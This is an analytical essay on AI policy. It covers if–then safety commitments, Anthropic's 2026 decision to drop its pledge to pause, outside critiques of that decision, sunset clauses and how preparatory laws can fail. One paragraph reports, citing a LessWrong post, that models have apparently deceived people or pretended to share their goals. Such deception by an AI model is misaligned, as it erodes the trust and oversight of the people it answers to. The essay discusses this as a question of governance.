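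An if–then commitment needs preparation behind it. A developer can leave a buffer by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, but the buffer has to cover the time needed to test the model and build the safeguards. Suppose testing takes 6 months, building the safeguards takes 20, and the relevant capability doubles every four months, like METR's time horizon. The developer would have to act when models were about 90 times less capable than the threshold, when few people would take a warning seriously. If it had already built the safeguards, it would need only the 6 months for testing and could wait until models were within a factor of about 2.8 of the threshold.

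People may also change their minds about a threshold as models get closer to it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that someone in 2020 might plausibly have written a commitment to pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done this, so the post argues that companies should pause. Researchers may have learned that some of these behaviours are less dangerous than they once seemed, but the companies that would have to pause are usually the ones judging whether this is so.

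Other critics object to waiting for a condition at all. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* supports a treaty that would take effect when AI reaches agreed red lines, and one critic asked in reply whether this means racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. The objection is strong if nobody has arranged inspections beforehand, but weaker if the treaty requires countries to open their data centres to inspectors from the first day and makes only the pause conditional.

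### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first major commitment of this kind. The company promised in 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, which implied that it would pause if they did not. It dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study was inconclusive, and developers have stronger models by the time such studies produce results. Governments had moved slowly and become more concerned with competition. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards for the next levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report according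 to which the highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services, is "currently not possible".

Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the revision, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the pledge was distorting the company's judgment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down while its rivals continued. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short, though he doesn't think the company made an unreasonable call. He also argues that pausing alone on ambiguous evidence would look like crying wolf.

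He still thinks the old policy did some good. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts it would have achieved this level of protection without the policy. The ASL-3 threshold was no clearer than the later ones, but Anthropic activated the safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger and could afford them. Companies seem less likely to keep an expensive promise when the evidence is ambiguous, and a pause is about the most expensive promise a company can make.

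In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have signalled serious danger, while a report that admits high risk and justifies releasing the model anyway would attract far less attention. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The revision also reduced trust in Anthropic, because the company had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. The original policy allowed looser safeguards only in an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 an escape clause let the company lower them if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

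Even so, Williams and Freund ended up with a more positive view than they started with. They would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than make a promise it wouldn't keep. The company kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models it uses only internally. They still object that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work. They also think that if competition prevents a pause, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone.

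Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will delay an extremely capable model until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match competitors that all have strong safeguards. Neither condition is likely to be met soon, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

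The policy's threshold for automated AI research has also been hard to define. Anthropic added it in 2024, split it in two in 2025, replaced both parts in February 2026, and revised the result in April and July. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much, for reasons plausibly connected to automation. METR's redacted November study suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But if other causes are slowing progress, AI could double its pace without making it twice as fast as in those earlier periods, and the threshold would not be met.

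Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as moves towards the legislation he wants. He may extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Scripps News reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. The shorter of the two waits in Amodei's outline for a law is more than four times as long.

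Karnofsky's defenders can say that Anthropic showed restraint voluntarily. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on news of the delay, so a short delay may cost companies less than they fear. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether the extra time was enough, so outsiders can't rely on it to do the same next year.

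Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of its new, nonbinding public goals almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that could match or exceed the outside researchers Anthropic pays to find ways around its biological weapons filters. Again, Anthropic assessed the result itself.

A law could fix part of what went wrong here. If every leading developer had to pause at the same threshold, a company that admitted crossing it would no longer lose its place to a domestic rival. But pausing would still cost the company money, so someone else would have to run or check the tests. Better incentives also wouldn't make the evidence clearer, so the law would have to state in advance what happens when tests can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous.

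### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This can reduce the loss from a needless policy. In the earlier example, reducing that loss from 30 to 10 raised the value of acting now from 22 to 34.

A sunset clause can also end a law that is still needed. Suppose this would lose the law's whole benefit of 100. The clause is then worth having only if the chance that the law expires when the danger is real is below 30%. If the benefit is 1,000, that limit falls to 3%. Sunset clauses therefore suit rules against moderate harms much better than rules against catastrophes.

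Congress can let a law expire even when almost everyone supports it. From 2007, federal inspectors checked whether American chemical plants were protecting dangerous materials from terrorists. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but a single senator blocked quick approval in the Senate, and the inspectors lost their authority. An AI law might also lapse if it came up for renewal during a budget dispute, or after a year that was quiet because the law had prevented accidents.

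The start date of a law's time limit also matters. If Congress passed a licensing law in mid-2027 with a three-year limit, and the licensing system took two years to build, legislators would have one year of experience with it when they voted on renewal. They would learn more if the three years began when the first licence was issued.

A scheduled review is safer than an expiry date where a lapse would be dangerous, because the law stays in force unless the legislature changes it. But legislators can ignore the review and leave a bad rule in place. They could reasonably let bans and licensing duties expire while keeping reporting rules permanent, since the government needs the reports to decide whether to renew the bans and duties. Where the possible harm is catastrophic, the law could instead extend the restrictions automatically for a few months whenever Congress fails to vote on renewal.

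### How preparation can fail

Preparation can replace action. Legislators who have funded a testing institute may feel that they have dealt with AI, and companies can point to the institute when they oppose anything stricter.

A government may also be unwilling to use what it has prepared. In the example with a closing probability of 10%, preparing is better than acting now only if the government would use the measure at least 77% of the times it should. The American record on rented chips gives little reason to assume it would. According to earlier research cited by Tewari, a staged decision counts as a real option only if someone will later make a meaningful choice about whether to use it. A commenter on a shorter version of the argument by Bullock (2026) also thought that the harder problem was deciding when to exercise the option.

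If–then laws partly address this because they can make action the default. For example, a law could require a licence for any model that has not passed a safety test by a certain date, unless a regulator publishes its reasons for an exemption. Officials would then have to defend doing nothing. The drawback is more false alarms, especially while the tests are as ambiguous as Anthropic found them.

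New powers can also be abused, and Bullock concedes that he can't promise otherwise. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason, after the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They rely on oversight by elected officials, which helps little if those officials are the ones misusing the power. Another of Bullock's commenters pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which makes it harder to keep expert staff whom the president can't direct.

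The risk of abuse differs between measures. Officials can do less damage with a good testing laboratory than with the authority to shut down a company's models. Licensing developers now would also create powers open to abuse, so this objection mainly supports doing nothing. In the example, preparing is worth 11.4 more than waiting unprepared. A 10% chance of abuse would cancel that advantage if the abuse did harm of 114, which is more than the measure's whole benefit.

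Finally, some opportunities can be used only once. A country that has lost access to chips will try to make its own, so a government can't rehearse a cut-off and expect the same effect later. A company that uses up its lead on an early pause won't have it for a later one. Political attention can also run out. If Congress uses its present interest in AI to pass a reporting law, it may not return to the subject for years. If passing the preparatory law raised the chance of losing the licence from 50% to 60%, instead of lowering it to 10%, preparation would be worth 11.4, less than waiting and about half as much as acting now.

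Congress could reduce this risk by putting the licensing requirement in the same bill as the reporting rule, but having it take effect only on a later date or when a set condition is met. The agency could hire staff and write tests in the meantime, and supporters would not need to win a second vote. However, the bill would need votes from legislators who may support reporting precisely because it doesn't commit them to licensing.
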